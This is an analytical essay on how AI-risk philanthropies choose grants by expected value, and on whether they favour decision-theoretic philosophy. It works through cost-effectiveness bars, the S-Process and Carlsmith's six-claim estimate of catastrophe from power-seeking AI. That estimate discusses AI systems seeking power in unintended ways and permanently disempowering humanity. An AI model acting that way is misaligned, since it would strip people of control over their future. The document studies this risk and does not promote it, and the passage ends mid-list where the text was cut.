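# Expected-Value Grantmaking and the Decision-Theoretic Philosophy of AI Risk

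## The argument and the terms it uses

Expected-value grantmaking is the practice of choosing grants by the good a funder expects from each dollar, with every possible result weighted by its probability. Several of the largest private funders of work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe their choices in roughly these terms, and they have also paid philosophers to write about AI. One argument is that a funder that needs probabilities and rankings will favour philosophers who produce them over philosophers who ask other questions, whatever the merits of either. Because a handful of funders supply much of the philanthropic money in this field, such a preference could affect which questions philosophers get to pursue about AI.

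Carlsmith's (2021) report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six claims: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) making them safe will be much harder than making them look attractive to deploy; (4) some of them will seek power in ways nobody intended; (5) this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control; and (6) that loss will amount to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each claim a probability, assuming that the earlier ones held, and arrived at about 5% overall. In May 2022 he raised the figure to more than 10%.

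In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, asks who gains when people talk about machines destroying humanity. He argues that the main beneficiaries are the companies that build the machines, because they can pose as indispensable guardians while legislators focus on systems that do not yet exist instead of on warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance. He does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is, or how much harm talking about it does.

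A funder who calculates expected value can use Carlsmith's figure almost directly. If a grant would cut the risk by a fraction *f*, the risk is *p*, and a catastrophe would destroy value *V*, the grant's expected benefit is *f × p × V*. Raising *p* from 5% to 10% therefore doubles the expected benefit of every such grant. The funder still has to find *f* and *V* elsewhere, since Carlsmith expressly left aside which measures would lower the risk and how they compare with work on other problems. If O'Sullivan is right, a grant that spreads fear of extinction also does political damage, which belongs in the calculation, but his essay gives no help in estimating how large that damage is.

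### Expected value

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a funder with a million dollars might have to choose between two applicants. A network of clinics would certainly save 100 lives. A research team has a 1% chance of preventing an epidemic that would kill 50,000 people, and will otherwise achieve nothing. The clinics have an expected value of 100 lives and the research team 0.01 × 50,000 = 500, so a funder who maximises expected value pays the researchers, even though they will very probably achieve nothing. If their chance of success were 0.1%, the research would have an expected value of only 50 lives, and the funder would choose the clinics. The decision therefore depends on whether the chance is above or below 0.2%, or one in 500, which hardly anyone could judge by intuition.

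Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* points out that reasonable people may depart from expected value out of several kinds of caution. A donor who most dreads the worst outcomes will favour the epidemic team even more strongly than someone maximising expected value would. A donor who hates spending money that makes no difference will favour the clinics, and one who distrusts probabilities based on thin evidence may do the same. These donors could agree on every fact in the example and still disagree about the grant, because they follow different decision rules. A decision rule is a general way of choosing among options whose results are uncertain, and maximising expected value is one such rule.

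Both proposals in the example were also measured in lives. If one applicant had proposed to improve the lives of chickens, the funder would have needed an exchange rate between chicken and human welfare to compare the two. A funder that works across many causes needs such comparisons all the time, and they lead to a priority ranking, which orders problems or projects by how much good further resources would do.

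### The movement and the funders

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and then do it. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the name to a group of Oxford academics in 2011 and describe the movement as a meeting of interests in clear reasoning, efficient charity and the long-run future. AlgorithmWatch, a group that scrutinises automated decision systems, criticises the movement's style of reasoning, attributing to its practitioners "a narrow view of human reason" taken from decision theory and economics. Members hold different views on maximising. Rethink Priorities quotes a warning by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that maximisation is "perilous".

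An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in a 2002 essay. Under his definition, a genocide or a world war does not count if humanity as a whole could recover from it. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a main consideration, or the main one, in deciding what we should do now. If humanity might last another million years, people not yet born vastly outnumber the living, so even a tiny cut in the probability of extinction has an enormous expected value. One can also worry about AI for the sake of people now alive, without relying on this argument. Carlsmith chose the year 2070 partly so that readers would picture the events in their own lifetimes or their children's.

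Four names recur among the funders. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises donors, above all Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that the two bodies provide "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety. It also puts climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, at about twenty times the AI total for 2024, which implies an AI total of roughly $450–750 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for donors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longview Philanthropy advises donors and runs its own funds. EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund served smaller applicants, making more than 820 grants since 2017 for just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each, by EA Funds'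 count. It closed in 2026, and EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which started with roughly $1 million and will typically make grants below $150,000.

The way these funders describe their grants suggests how they choose them. Coefficient Giving tells outside donors that it can usually find them grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar that Good Ventures spends on AI safety. That comparison makes sense only if very different projects can be measured on one scale. EA Funds expects most of the new fund's grants to return little or nothing and an occasional great success to make up for the rest, an approach usually called hits-based giving. Governments, universities and AI companies also fund research on AI risk, but the argument does not concern them.

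### Kinds of philosophy

Decision-theoretic philosophy of AI risk studies the subject using probabilities, utilities (numbers for how good or bad an outcome is) and formal rules of rational choice. Analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking departments and prizes explicit argument and careful definition, is far broader, though people often equate the two. Much analytic philosophy contains no probabilities, and some of it opposes adding up the value of outcomes.

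In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, the moral philosopher Alice Crary points to an opposing view from effective altruism's own philosophical tradition, and even its own university. Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, all at Oxford during and after the Second World War, made room for the view that a person can recognise some values only from an engaged standpoint and with a trained sensibility. Foot held that promoting others' good is one aim within morality, alongside others such as giving people what they are owed, and not the standard for judging every action. If she was right, "the most good per dollar" is a confused target, and a better estimate of it will not help.

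Critical and continental philosophers mainly examine concepts, history, power and experience, and seldom produce numerical estimates. Schuster and Woods take this approach to Bostrom's essay in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021). They object that his definition leaves out genocide, although its perpetrators try to remake the human condition permanently, and they draw on Hannah Arendt's account of people stripped of any political existence. From Theodor Adorno they take the suspicion that "humanity" can become an empty word that lets particular interests pass for everyone's. In a later chapter, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, they add that they have found nobody in the field who discusses what "existential" means. Their criticism does not yield a probability, but it could change a calculation, because a funder who accepted it would count different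 events as the worst ones.

These lines are rough, and people on both sides cross them. Carlsmith avoided modelling AI systems as maximisers of a utility function, called his own estimate "highly-unstable" and hoped that readers would care more about the arguments than about the number. Bostrom's essay ranks dangers by likelihood, but Schuster and Woods observe that he calculated nothing. O'Sullivan works in a school of English and digital humanities and is not a philosopher by profession. The oddest case may be contractualism, a moral theory on which an act is right if one can justify it to each person it affects. It gives no weight to sums of welfare as such, but Rethink Priorities used it to compare funding options by the strength of the moral claims that each dollar addresses. On their analysis it favours the surest global health programmes over work on existential risk, so philosophers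 outside the expected-value camp can evidently supply a ranking too.

### The argument, step by step

With these terms in place, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The main funders of work on AI risk choose grants by estimated expected value.
2. To choose in this way, a funder needs probabilities, a decision rule and a common ranking of results.
3. Decision-theoretic philosophy supplies these things, and other traditions mostly do not.
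4. Funders pay for work that supplies the inputs they need.
5. So these funders favour decision-theoretic philosophy.

Premise 2 is less secure than the plain logic it resembles, because a grantmaker can aim at expected value by relying on practised judgement, without writing down a probability. Such a person might want a philosopher's help in noticing what matters, but a historian or a critic of institutions may be as good at that as a decision theorist.

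Premise 3 has some support from Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found many speculative calculations of when and how control might be lost, and little on infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology firms. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they searched for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", and scholars who reject that framing would often write about AI without using them.

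There is also a gap between premise 4 and the conclusion. Funders can pay forecasters, economists and engineers for probability estimates, so they will turn to philosophers only for something these people do not provide, or that funders believe they do not. The conclusion is comparative, so it would hold even if funders spent very little on philosophy, as long as most of that money went to one kind.

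### Two explanations

Suppose the conclusion is true. It does not follow that the favoured philosophy is any good, or that it is bad.

According to the usefulness explanation, funders favour this philosophy because it improves their decisions, in ways that people who do not share their outlook could also see. A funder cannot avoid betting on the future, and Carlsmith remarks that our actions often express such bets even when nobody has made a forecast. A philosopher who makes the bet explicit, or shows that it depends on an unexamined attitude to risk, helps both the funder and the funder's critics, who now know what to attack. A commenter on Richard Yetter Chappell's *When is Philosophy Worth Funding?* applies this standard bluntly, doubting that any new argument for utilitarianism will shift the beliefs of important decision-makers and asking for philosophers who will help to improve existing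 policies and decision tools.

The method explanation is that funders favour the philosophy that fits their own procedures, training and vocabulary. Campos and Schiff describe the culture around AI-risk philanthropy as one that prefers "systematic and quantitative calculation" for settling what is true or right, and they report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". Crary argues that effective altruism owes its success mainly to its compatibility with existing political and economic institutions, and that its measures have a "measurability bias" that favours easily counted effects. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, treat ranking and measurement as practices through which the movement's members establish their authority.

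If funders support this philosophy mainly because it is useful, we would expect its conclusions to change some grants, including in ways the funders did not welcome. Funders with other training and other values would come to want the same work. Historians and critical theorists would get money whenever they had something to say that bears on a live decision, and elegant decision theory that could not affect any grant would lose funding. If funders support the work mainly because of its method, we would expect grants to stay much the same whatever the philosophers conclude, and no one outside the funders' own circle to want the work. Objections in formal notation would find support where the same objections in ordinary prose would not, and funders would keep paying for technically accomplished papers that never bear on a decision.

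Chappell's own experience shows how hard it is to interpret single cases. His impression is that funders in the effective altruism movement prefer public outreach and narrowly targeted applied work to general ethical theory. He says his own project in general theory has attracted little interest, though it is broadly utilitarian and so likely to appeal to them. This seems to be evidence that funders choose work for its usefulness, since sympathy with the conclusions was not enough. But he warns that he has a stake in the matter, and a preference for targeted projects with clear outputs could itself be a methodological habit.

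A funder who says that a paper helped may be right, but one who simply likes papers of that kind would sincerely say the same, so funders' testimony cannot distinguish the two explanations either. Both explanations can also be true. An organisation that hires people for their skill with estimates will find numerical work easier to absorb, so the work will be more useful to it than to a foundation that hired differently.

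## Expected-value grantmaking and how AI grants are actually chosen

Coefficient Giving has publicly explained how it estimates the value of a grant, and for its global health work the explanation matches premise 1 almost exactly. Its AI grantmaking has the same aim and uses much of the same language, but people who have made AI grants describe a rather different way of choosing them.

### A unit, a bar and a paint scanner

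A funder that pays for both tuberculosis drugs and economic reform has to decide how much extra income is worth a year of life. Coefficient Giving measures benefits in a unit it writes as $CG, which is the benefit of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Its *Cost-Effectiveness* values a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year at about 100 $CG, because the funder assumes that the same percentage rise in income does everyone equal good. *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* (Hickman, 2025) gives the benefit to a person with income *y* who gains *g* as 50,000 × ln((*y* + *g*) / *y*) $CG. Doubling anyone's income for a year therefore counts as about 35,000 $CG.

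Coefficient Giving counts health gains in disability-adjusted life years, the usual measure in global health, which add the years people lose to early death to the healthy years they lose to illness. It values each of these years at about 100,000 $CG. Most of the studies behind this figure find that people would give up between six months and ten years of income for one more healthy year, which puts the value between 25,000 and 500,000 $CG, and the funder chose a number from the middle. Using a different value from this range could make every health grant look up to four times worse or five times better compared with a grant that raises incomes.

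The return on a grant is its benefit in $CG divided by its cost in dollars. Hickman calculates this as benefits per year × years of benefit × chance of success ÷ cost. The funding bar, the minimum expected return a grant must reach, is currently about 2,000, or a year of healthy life for every $50. Coefficient Giving funds the strongest opportunities first, so more money lowers the bar and better projects raise it.

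A grant of about $350,000 illustrates the full method. It funded work on a handheld X-ray device that detects lead in paint, which inspectors could use in countries where lead paint is still common. The steps below come from Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025). A back-of-the-envelope calculation is a rough numerical model of a grant's expected benefit and cost.

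| Step | Estimate | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the work yields a published reference method | 50% | |
| Share of the lead burden that comes from paint | 5% | |
| Share of the burden in countries that adopt the method | 20% | |
| Fall in lead exposure from paint in those countries | 32% | 0.16% of the whole lead burden |
| Yearly lead burden in low- and middle-income countries | 2.3 trillion $CG | 3.65 billion $CG a year |
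| Credit for developing the method, as against using it | 10% | 365 million $CG a year |
| Years by which the grant brings the method forward | 8 | 2.9 billion $CG |
| The funder's share of the credit for development | 80% | 2.3 billion $CG |
| Cost | $350,000 | a return of about 6,500 |

As with Carlsmith's six claims, each estimate here assumes the earlier ones. The staff call two of the inputs, the 10% credit and the eight years, important but speculative. They also checked that the return stays above 2,000 when any one input moves to the pessimistic end of its range. But two pessimistic inputs together can disqualify the grant. If adopting countries account for 10% of the burden instead of 20%, and development deserves 5% of the credit instead of 10%, the return falls to about 1,600.

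Staff also revise these estimates. More than a year after funding a trial of statins against tuberculosis, they lowered their estimate of its chance of success from 40% to 30% and raised their estimate of the years it would save from one to three. On balance the grant looked better, but for reasons they had not foreseen.

Some evidence suggests that the probabilities in these models are sound. Hickman reports an internal review of about 1,000 predictions that staff had logged about their grants. Events they rated about 40% likely happened about 35% of the time. Nobody can check a probability of AI catastrophe by 2070 this way, because there are no past cases to compare it with.

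Even in global health, Coefficient Giving does not choose grants by expected-value estimates alone. It may skip the full analysis for very small or hard-to-model grants, and it weighs a grantee's leadership and expert advice alongside the estimate. It also warns that models can overvalue whatever is easy to measure and undervalue basic research and policy change. Work on AI risk is largely basic research and policy work.

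### Hits, worldviews and causes

Coefficient Giving would accept either a near-certain return of 3,000 or a 10% chance of a return of 30,000, since both have the same expected value. The second is an example of hits-based giving, which EA Funds also practises. Hits-based giving follows from maximising expected value without any special dislike of failure, but it makes a funder's judgement hard to check. Someone who makes ten grants, each with a 10% chance of success, has about a one in three chance of seeing all ten fail even if every estimate was right, so ten failures could reflect either good or bad judgement.

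Coefficient Giving uses worldview diversification, rather than a single calculation, to allocate money across causes. It divides its money among several broad approaches to doing good, each based on different moral and empirical views, because it sees no clear right answer to some of the questions that separate them. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Luke Muehlhauser wrote around the end of 2020 that the AI governance grants were part of a portfolio motivated by longtermism, and that the organisation was still working out what bar to use for it. The farm animal team also has its own bar. A contributor to the discussion of *Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism* concluded that a funder with separate pots should set a threshold for each, compare projects only within a pot, and save money when too few projects pass.

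A strict maximiser would have trouble with this arrangement, because they would weight each worldview by its probability. If trillions of future lives are at stake on one view, that view would probably get most of the money even at a low weight. Splitting the budget avoids that result, but expected-value calculations within a pot cannot determine how large the pot should be. The share that goes to AI therefore depends partly on a judgement not derived from the bar.

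Within a worldview, three criteria guide the choice of causes: importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and tractability (how far extra effort would help). A common way to make them precise is to multiply three ratios:

(good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

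The middle terms cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar, so the criteria are factors of expected value. Neglectedness also affects estimates for single grants. Hickman assumes by default that a grant brings its benefit forward by five years, with more in neglected areas and less where somebody else would probably have done the work soon. But people can also use the criteria to organize a discussion without estimating any figures, and the resulting ranking is then only as precise as the discussion.

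### Choosing AI grants

Coefficient Giving says that its published method mostly concerns global health and wellbeing, "where our methods to evaluate cost-effectiveness are most developed", and that similar principles guide the rest of its work. Hickman writes that staff often make back-of-the-envelope calculations, which are "especially common" in global health and wellbeing. Calculations for AI grants usually lack one quantity, the fraction by which a given grant would lower the risk. The scanner grant had a list of intermediate steps, each with some outside evidence behind it. A fellowship for a young AI safety researcher has steps too, but few people would claim to know what share of the risk it would remove.

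In 2026, FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, ran it on 18 AI safety proposals, each at three levels of donation. Impact itself was too contested to forecast, so the company forecast whether, by the end of 2028, some outside body would take a costly, documented action that relied on the project's work. It estimated that $1 million would raise from 39% to 70% the chance that the campaign group ControlAI gets 250 parliamentarians to support its statements. For the research group Timaeus, it estimated that $589,000 would raise from 46% to 49% the chance that two outside safety organisations use or extend its methods.

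The company warns against concluding that ControlAI is the better grant, because some outcomes matter more than others. An expected-value calculation needs to weigh that difference, and the figures leave it out. The company also left out proposals that did not suit the question, including some that aim to raise public awareness. The figures are best taken as an illustration, since the company was demonstrating its own product and none of the outcomes is due before 2028.

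The fullest account of how Coefficient Giving has chosen AI grants comes from Ajeya Cotra, who took over its technical AI safety grants in late 2023. In 2025 she told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that the same funder has supported, that a fairly junior member of staff usually finds an opportunity and puts together material to convince a manager. The manager then convinces someone higher up, through two, three or sometimes four layers. She described a process of persuasion and named no figure that a proposal had to reach, though she did not rule out that the material might include a rough calculation.

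She thought most decisions on technical AI safety grants from 2015 to 2022 relied on heuristics such as "This person's a cool researcher and they care about AI safety." She found this reasonable but unsatisfying, because nobody had spelled out how, for example, research into the inner workings of AI models would prevent an AI takeover. Her own first grants relied on similar heuristics. She made about 50 emergency grants in six weeks after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and its foundation left hundreds of people without money it had promised them.

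Later she took a more demanding approach, spending much of her effort on one narrow call for proposals for tests of what AI agents can do. The call included a detailed account of what a good test would look like and why it would matter, and it led to $25 million in grants. For renewals and people the organisation already knew, she still used heuristics, considering whether applicants seemed to share the goal of reducing takeover risk and whether they had a good research record.

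Her alternative to heuristics was a worked-out argument, not a calculation. She wanted to be able to say which problem a piece of research addressed, why it might succeed and what success would mean. She also fairly reported the case against her approach. Forming such views takes months, during which the funder gives out little money. A sensible funder would still hedge among competing opinions at the end, so it might as well rely on advisers from the start. Even a funder that cared only about expected value could make this cost-benefit argument for skipping the analysis. Still, outsiders would find it hard to distinguish the criterion "cares about AI safety" from "agrees with us".

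Cotra also traced the demand for probabilities to the people leading the funder. She worked there for more than six years before she made a grant, and spent much of that time on long research reports about when transformative AI might arrive and how it might take over. She credited this to Holden Karnofsky, then her manager, who wanted to work out such questions in depth. She guessed that under different leadership the organisation would probably have paid outside institutes to think about them, and said the leadership's demand for such research fell after he left in 2023. By 2025 she was working for a new director who wanted to know what view of AI should inform the strategy. If she is right, the grants process did not itself require the research, which particular people wanted mainly to decide on strategy.

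The closest thing to a count of how often grants rest on calculations comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, whose grants averaged about $42,000. When a donor asked how many evaluations involved a calculation, one fund manager guessed that explicit calculations were behind 5–20% of grants. Another manager had made calculations for whole classes of grant, such as independent researchers or websites, and then mostly applied rough heuristics to individual applications. A third approach was to compare each application with an imagined grant that only just deserved funding, and ask whether it would do more good than several such grants with the same total cost.

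These are guesses and recollections, but they are consistent with each other and make economic sense. An hour of modelling is a large overhead for one $42,000 grant but a small one when spread over a hundred similar grants. Comparing a grant with a marginal one serves the same purpose as a funding bar, without the explicit calculation.

### Combining the recommenders' judgements

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also puts numbers on every applicant, but it uses a different method, called the S-Process (the S is for simulation). Several recommenders assess the applications independently and then discuss them. For each applicant, every recommender provides a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good they think each further dollar would do. The first dollars to a small organisation may be very valuable and the millionth worth nothing. The recommenders and the funder then use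 these curves to simulate many ways of delegating the money, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Its call for applications, *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, explains that recommenders may adjust their curves after talking to one another.

The way the curves are combined affects who gets funded. Suppose one recommender values the next dollar to a laboratory at 8 and to a newsletter at 3, while a colleague values them at 1 and 6. If the fund averaged the scores, both applicants would get 4.5 and could lose to a third applicant whom everyone scores at 5. If each recommender directs a share of the money, the laboratory and the newsletter both get funded. A recommender from an earlier round described the process as working in this second way, with no vote and with funding depending on who most wants to fund an applicant.

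The fund's procedure resembles expected-value maximisation in that it uses marginal returns and a common budget, and sends the next dollar where a recommender rates it highest. But the inputs are whatever the recommenders believe. They don't have to derive their curves from probabilities or justify them with a model, so a historian or a political theorist could fill one in as easily as an economist. One recommender's 8 need not mean the same as another's. The 2024 round also ran a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track beside its Main Track, each with different recommenders, so some differences in values probably entered through who was chosen.

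### When success might do harm

Hits-based giving copes well with grants that achieve nothing, and much less well with grants that make things worse. Muehlhauser illustrated this with two imaginary grants of $1 million each. One has a 60% chance of no effect and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit:

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit.

The other has the same 40% chance of the large benefit, a 40% chance of no effect and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

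0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit.

The harmful result is half as likely as the good one, and it halves the expected value. With a bar of 30 units per million dollars, a funder would refuse the grant that risks harm and fund the other. If the chance of harm rose to 40%, the same as the chance of the good result, the expected value would be zero.

Sign uncertainty, not knowing whether reaching a goal would do good or harm, is common in AI governance. Muehlhauser asked whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or raise it by favouring development in states with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics less zero-sum, or it might leave too little time to prepare. He encountered this uncertainty more often in AI governance than in technical AI safety, and said it was often reason enough for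 his organisation not to prioritise a goal. At the time, the organisation had no settled list of goals worth pursuing.

Research on the direction of effects is attractive to a funder in this position. If an inexpensive study could reliably predict whether the second grant would do harm, the funder would decline it in the harmful 20% of cases and keep the benefit in the others, raising the expected value from 20 units back to 40. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information, and it depends on the study being able to change the decision. If nobody can find out whether regulation would help, a paper on the question is worth nothing to the grantmaker, however good it is as scholarship.

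Muehlhauser's organisation favoured such research, along with advice to governments and efforts to bring able people into the field. One of its staff said that every AI-related project he looked into seemed nearly as likely to do harm as good, and that he ended up funding almost entirely knowledge and talent. A weakness of training people is that it only postpones the doubt about whether the work will do harm or good, since they will go on to pursue some goal. The delay helps if they know more by the time they act.

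This reasoning doesn't require philosophers in particular. Whether strict rules drive AI development abroad is a question for economists and international relations scholars. Muehlhauser opened with a historical example. In 1991 two American foundations paid for a study of the Soviet nuclear arsenal, which helped persuade senators to create a programme that had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. He used the example to show how large a hit can be, but did not estimate what the foundations could have expected when they funded the study.

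### Has the movement given up calculating?

The philosopher David Thorstad, a persistent critic of longtermism, thinks that effective altruists have changed their practice without explaining why. He devoted two posts to the change on his blog, Reflective Altruism, where *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) refers to the "declining role of cost-effectiveness analysis" in the movement. According to a forum contributor called smountjoy, Thorstad objects that people who used to dismiss political action because it lacked a detailed analysis now promote longtermist projects with little or no analysis. Thorstad suggests that if no new argument prompted the change, critics have grounds to look for a sociological explanation.

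The contributor admitted to having switched too. Their best explanation was that they had reassessed the strength of the arguments, but the situation still looked like motivated reasoning. The post also recalled an explanation Karnofsky once gave: he began with a narrow focus because that was manageable, widened it as he learned more, and had insisted on cost-effectiveness analysis only for practical reasons. This account is second-hand, and the contributor apologised in advance for any distortion. Still, it gives a reason for the change that fits a funder moving into areas where good data are scarce.

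The staff member who was stuck with knowledge and talent, answering a similar complaint, said that people at Open Philanthropy still made plenty of these calculations internally. Later evidence supports this for part of the organisation. Open Philanthropy published two guides to the method in 2025. Webster (2026), in *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work*, writes "we love a good" back-of-the-envelope calculation and describes an in-house tool that uses AI to draft them for a grant investigator to check. At least at this funder, staff seem to have kept making these calculations in global health while a good deal of money and attention moved to a subject where they make fewer. Thorstad could accept that and keep his objection, because the projects with the largest claimed benefits would then have the least analysis behind them.

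Thorstad also thinks that giving a probability can be worse than giving none. He objects to assigning a 1% chance to an implausible claim about the far future with little evidence behind it, and then relying on the size of the stakes to make the case, since one could do the same for any number of wild claims. Chappell replied that people differ in what they find implausible to begin with, and that refusing to give any estimate in effect gives the possibility no weight at all. Both want reasons for a probability, but they disagree about who has to supply them. This matters for AI risk because the case for funding depends so heavily on the size of the stakes.

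### Aim, vocabulary and calculation

Premise 1 is false if it means that these funders work out an expected value for each AI grant. The only available figure is a guess by the Long-Term Future Fund's manager that a fifth of grants or fewer involve explicit calculations. Cotra's account of the larger funder also suggests that such calculations are not the usual practice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does require numbers from its recommenders, but they use those numbers to record judgements they reached by other means.

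The premise that funders choose AI grants by expected value is much stronger as a claim about their aim, which has observable effects. A funder that only wanted to support respectable AI research would have no reason to reject a popular policy goal because its long-run effect might be negative, or to compare an application with the least valuable grant it would make. It also would not expect most of its grants to fail. Thinking in these terms does constrain funders' decisions, although they can also use a phrase such as "good in expectation" to justify a decision based mainly on liking the applicant.

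Staff who judge a proposal by the researcher's record have little use for a philosopher's probability estimates. Probabilities and rankings matter earlier, when someone decides how much money AI should get, which dangers deserve most of it and which goals are safe to pursue. Because few people make those decisions and the sums are large, one report like Carlsmith's could in principle influence hundreds of grants whose investigators never consult it. If funders do favour decision-theoretic philosophy, the preference is therefore more likely to come from the people who set strategy than from those who assess applications.

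## What decision-theoretic philosophy of AI risk gives a funder

A funder has to decide how likely an AI catastrophe is, what rule to follow when results are uncertain, and how AI ranks against other causes. According to Premise 3, decision-theoretic philosophy answers these questions and other traditions mostly do not. Philosophers have offered an answer to each, though they took much of the material from other fields. One of the best-known answers came from a philosopher on a funder's own staff.

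### A probability of catastrophe

Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford (Open Philanthropy staff page, *Joe Carlsmith*). In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), he recalls joining the funder full-time in 2019, when it was setting up a team to investigate and document the beliefs behind its choice of causes. One of the team's models was GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its estimates of what malaria nets and similar programmes achieve. The team wanted thoughtful outsiders to be able to follow the staff's views on AI without trusting the staff, and then either agree or point out the mistake. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI was close to philosophy made to order for a funder, but when he posted it as *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he described its conclusions as his own rough views, not the institution's.

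All six claims in the report concern the period up to 2070. The table lists Carlsmith's probability for each claim next to the short name that Thorstad, the critic of longtermism, gives it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

| Claim | Probability, if the earlier claims hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can build strategically capable AI agents at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
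| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-seeking: some of them seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

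Carlsmith gives a few lines of reasons for each figure. The 65% for Possibility is his own forecast of AI progress, which draws on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. His 20% doubt about Incentives comes mainly from the chance that collections of specialised tools will do the work instead. He gives Alignment difficulty only 40% because a system needs to be safe only in the situations it will actually meet, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many faults before deployment. He also gives Disempowerment 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of the end of human control.

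Multiplying the figures gives an exact result even if the claims depend on one another, as long as each probability takes the earlier claims as true. Estimating probabilities that way is hard. Someone might give Disempowerment 10%, judging by how competent governments and companies look today. But if the first four claims were true, people would already have released dangerous systems and suffered a trillion dollars of damage despite any warnings. That would be evidence that the world handles the problem badly, so the figure should be higher. Leaving it at 10% would lower the total from 5.1% to 1.3%.

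Carlsmith names two other weaknesses of the method. First, people seldom give any claim a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the total. Ten steps at 80% each, for example, multiply to about 11%. He checked for this by restating the case as three claims, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. But he already had his first answer in mind, and he admits that the check does little. Second, AI systems could cause a catastrophe even if one of the six claims were false, for example if somebody built them out of curiosity rather than for profit. He would add a percentage point or two for that. He leaves out cases in which people use obedient AI systems to cause harm.

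With all his inputs at their low or high ends, the total runs from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. The May 2022 note that raised the total above 10% gives no new figures for the separate claims. Modest increases, to 60% for Alignment difficulty and 55% for Disempowerment, would be enough. By 2025 he was writing of a "double-digit" probability that the technology would destroy humanity's whole future, and he no longer set a 2070 limit.

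Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put his own numbers into the same six claims before looking at Carlsmith's. He reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, then about 4% on reflection, which is lower than Carlsmith's estimate mostly because Shah is more hopeful about remedies. This is weak corroboration, since both men come from the same small field, and Carlsmith notes that the people he talks to about AI are heavily selected for worrying about it. Shah's exercise does show that someone who rejects the report's numbers can still use it to find which claim the disagreement is about.

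A funder can also ask which claim a project would affect. If a grant lowered Alignment difficulty from 40% to 38%, the total would also fall by a twentieth. Lowering Incentives by the same two points, from 80% to 78%, would cut the total by only a fortieth. These calculations hold only if the project doesn't change the other probabilities. A safety method that removed the obvious faults but left the hidden ones might lower Alignment difficulty and raise Power-seeking.

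It would be a stretch to say that only decision-theoretic philosophy could have produced these probabilities. They rest on forecasts of technology and judgements about companies and governments, which an economist or a professional forecaster could also make. Carlsmith deliberately avoided utility functions. The claim that belongs most clearly to moral philosophy is Catastrophe, and he gave it 95% while saying that he had not thought about it very much. His skill as a philosopher went into dividing the question and defining its terms, such as the difference between a system that is safe everywhere and one that is safe enough in practice. That work was useful, and the funder evidently valued the resulting figures, because it later offered prizes for arguments that would change such probabilities.

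### Bostrom's rule

A funder that accepts a figure of 5% still has to decide how to act on it. Bostrom proposed a rule he called Maxipok: anyone acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts that he had argued in an earlier paper, "Astronomical Waste", that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for risk-neutral total utilitarians. They judge the world by its total welfare and gambles by their expected value.

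The reasoning behind the rule has four steps.

1. If humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, the future may hold vastly more people than are alive now, so its value is enormous.
2. By comparison, a future after such a catastrophe is worth almost nothing.
3. Futures without a catastrophe do not differ much in value from one another, or at least nothing we do now will make much difference between them.
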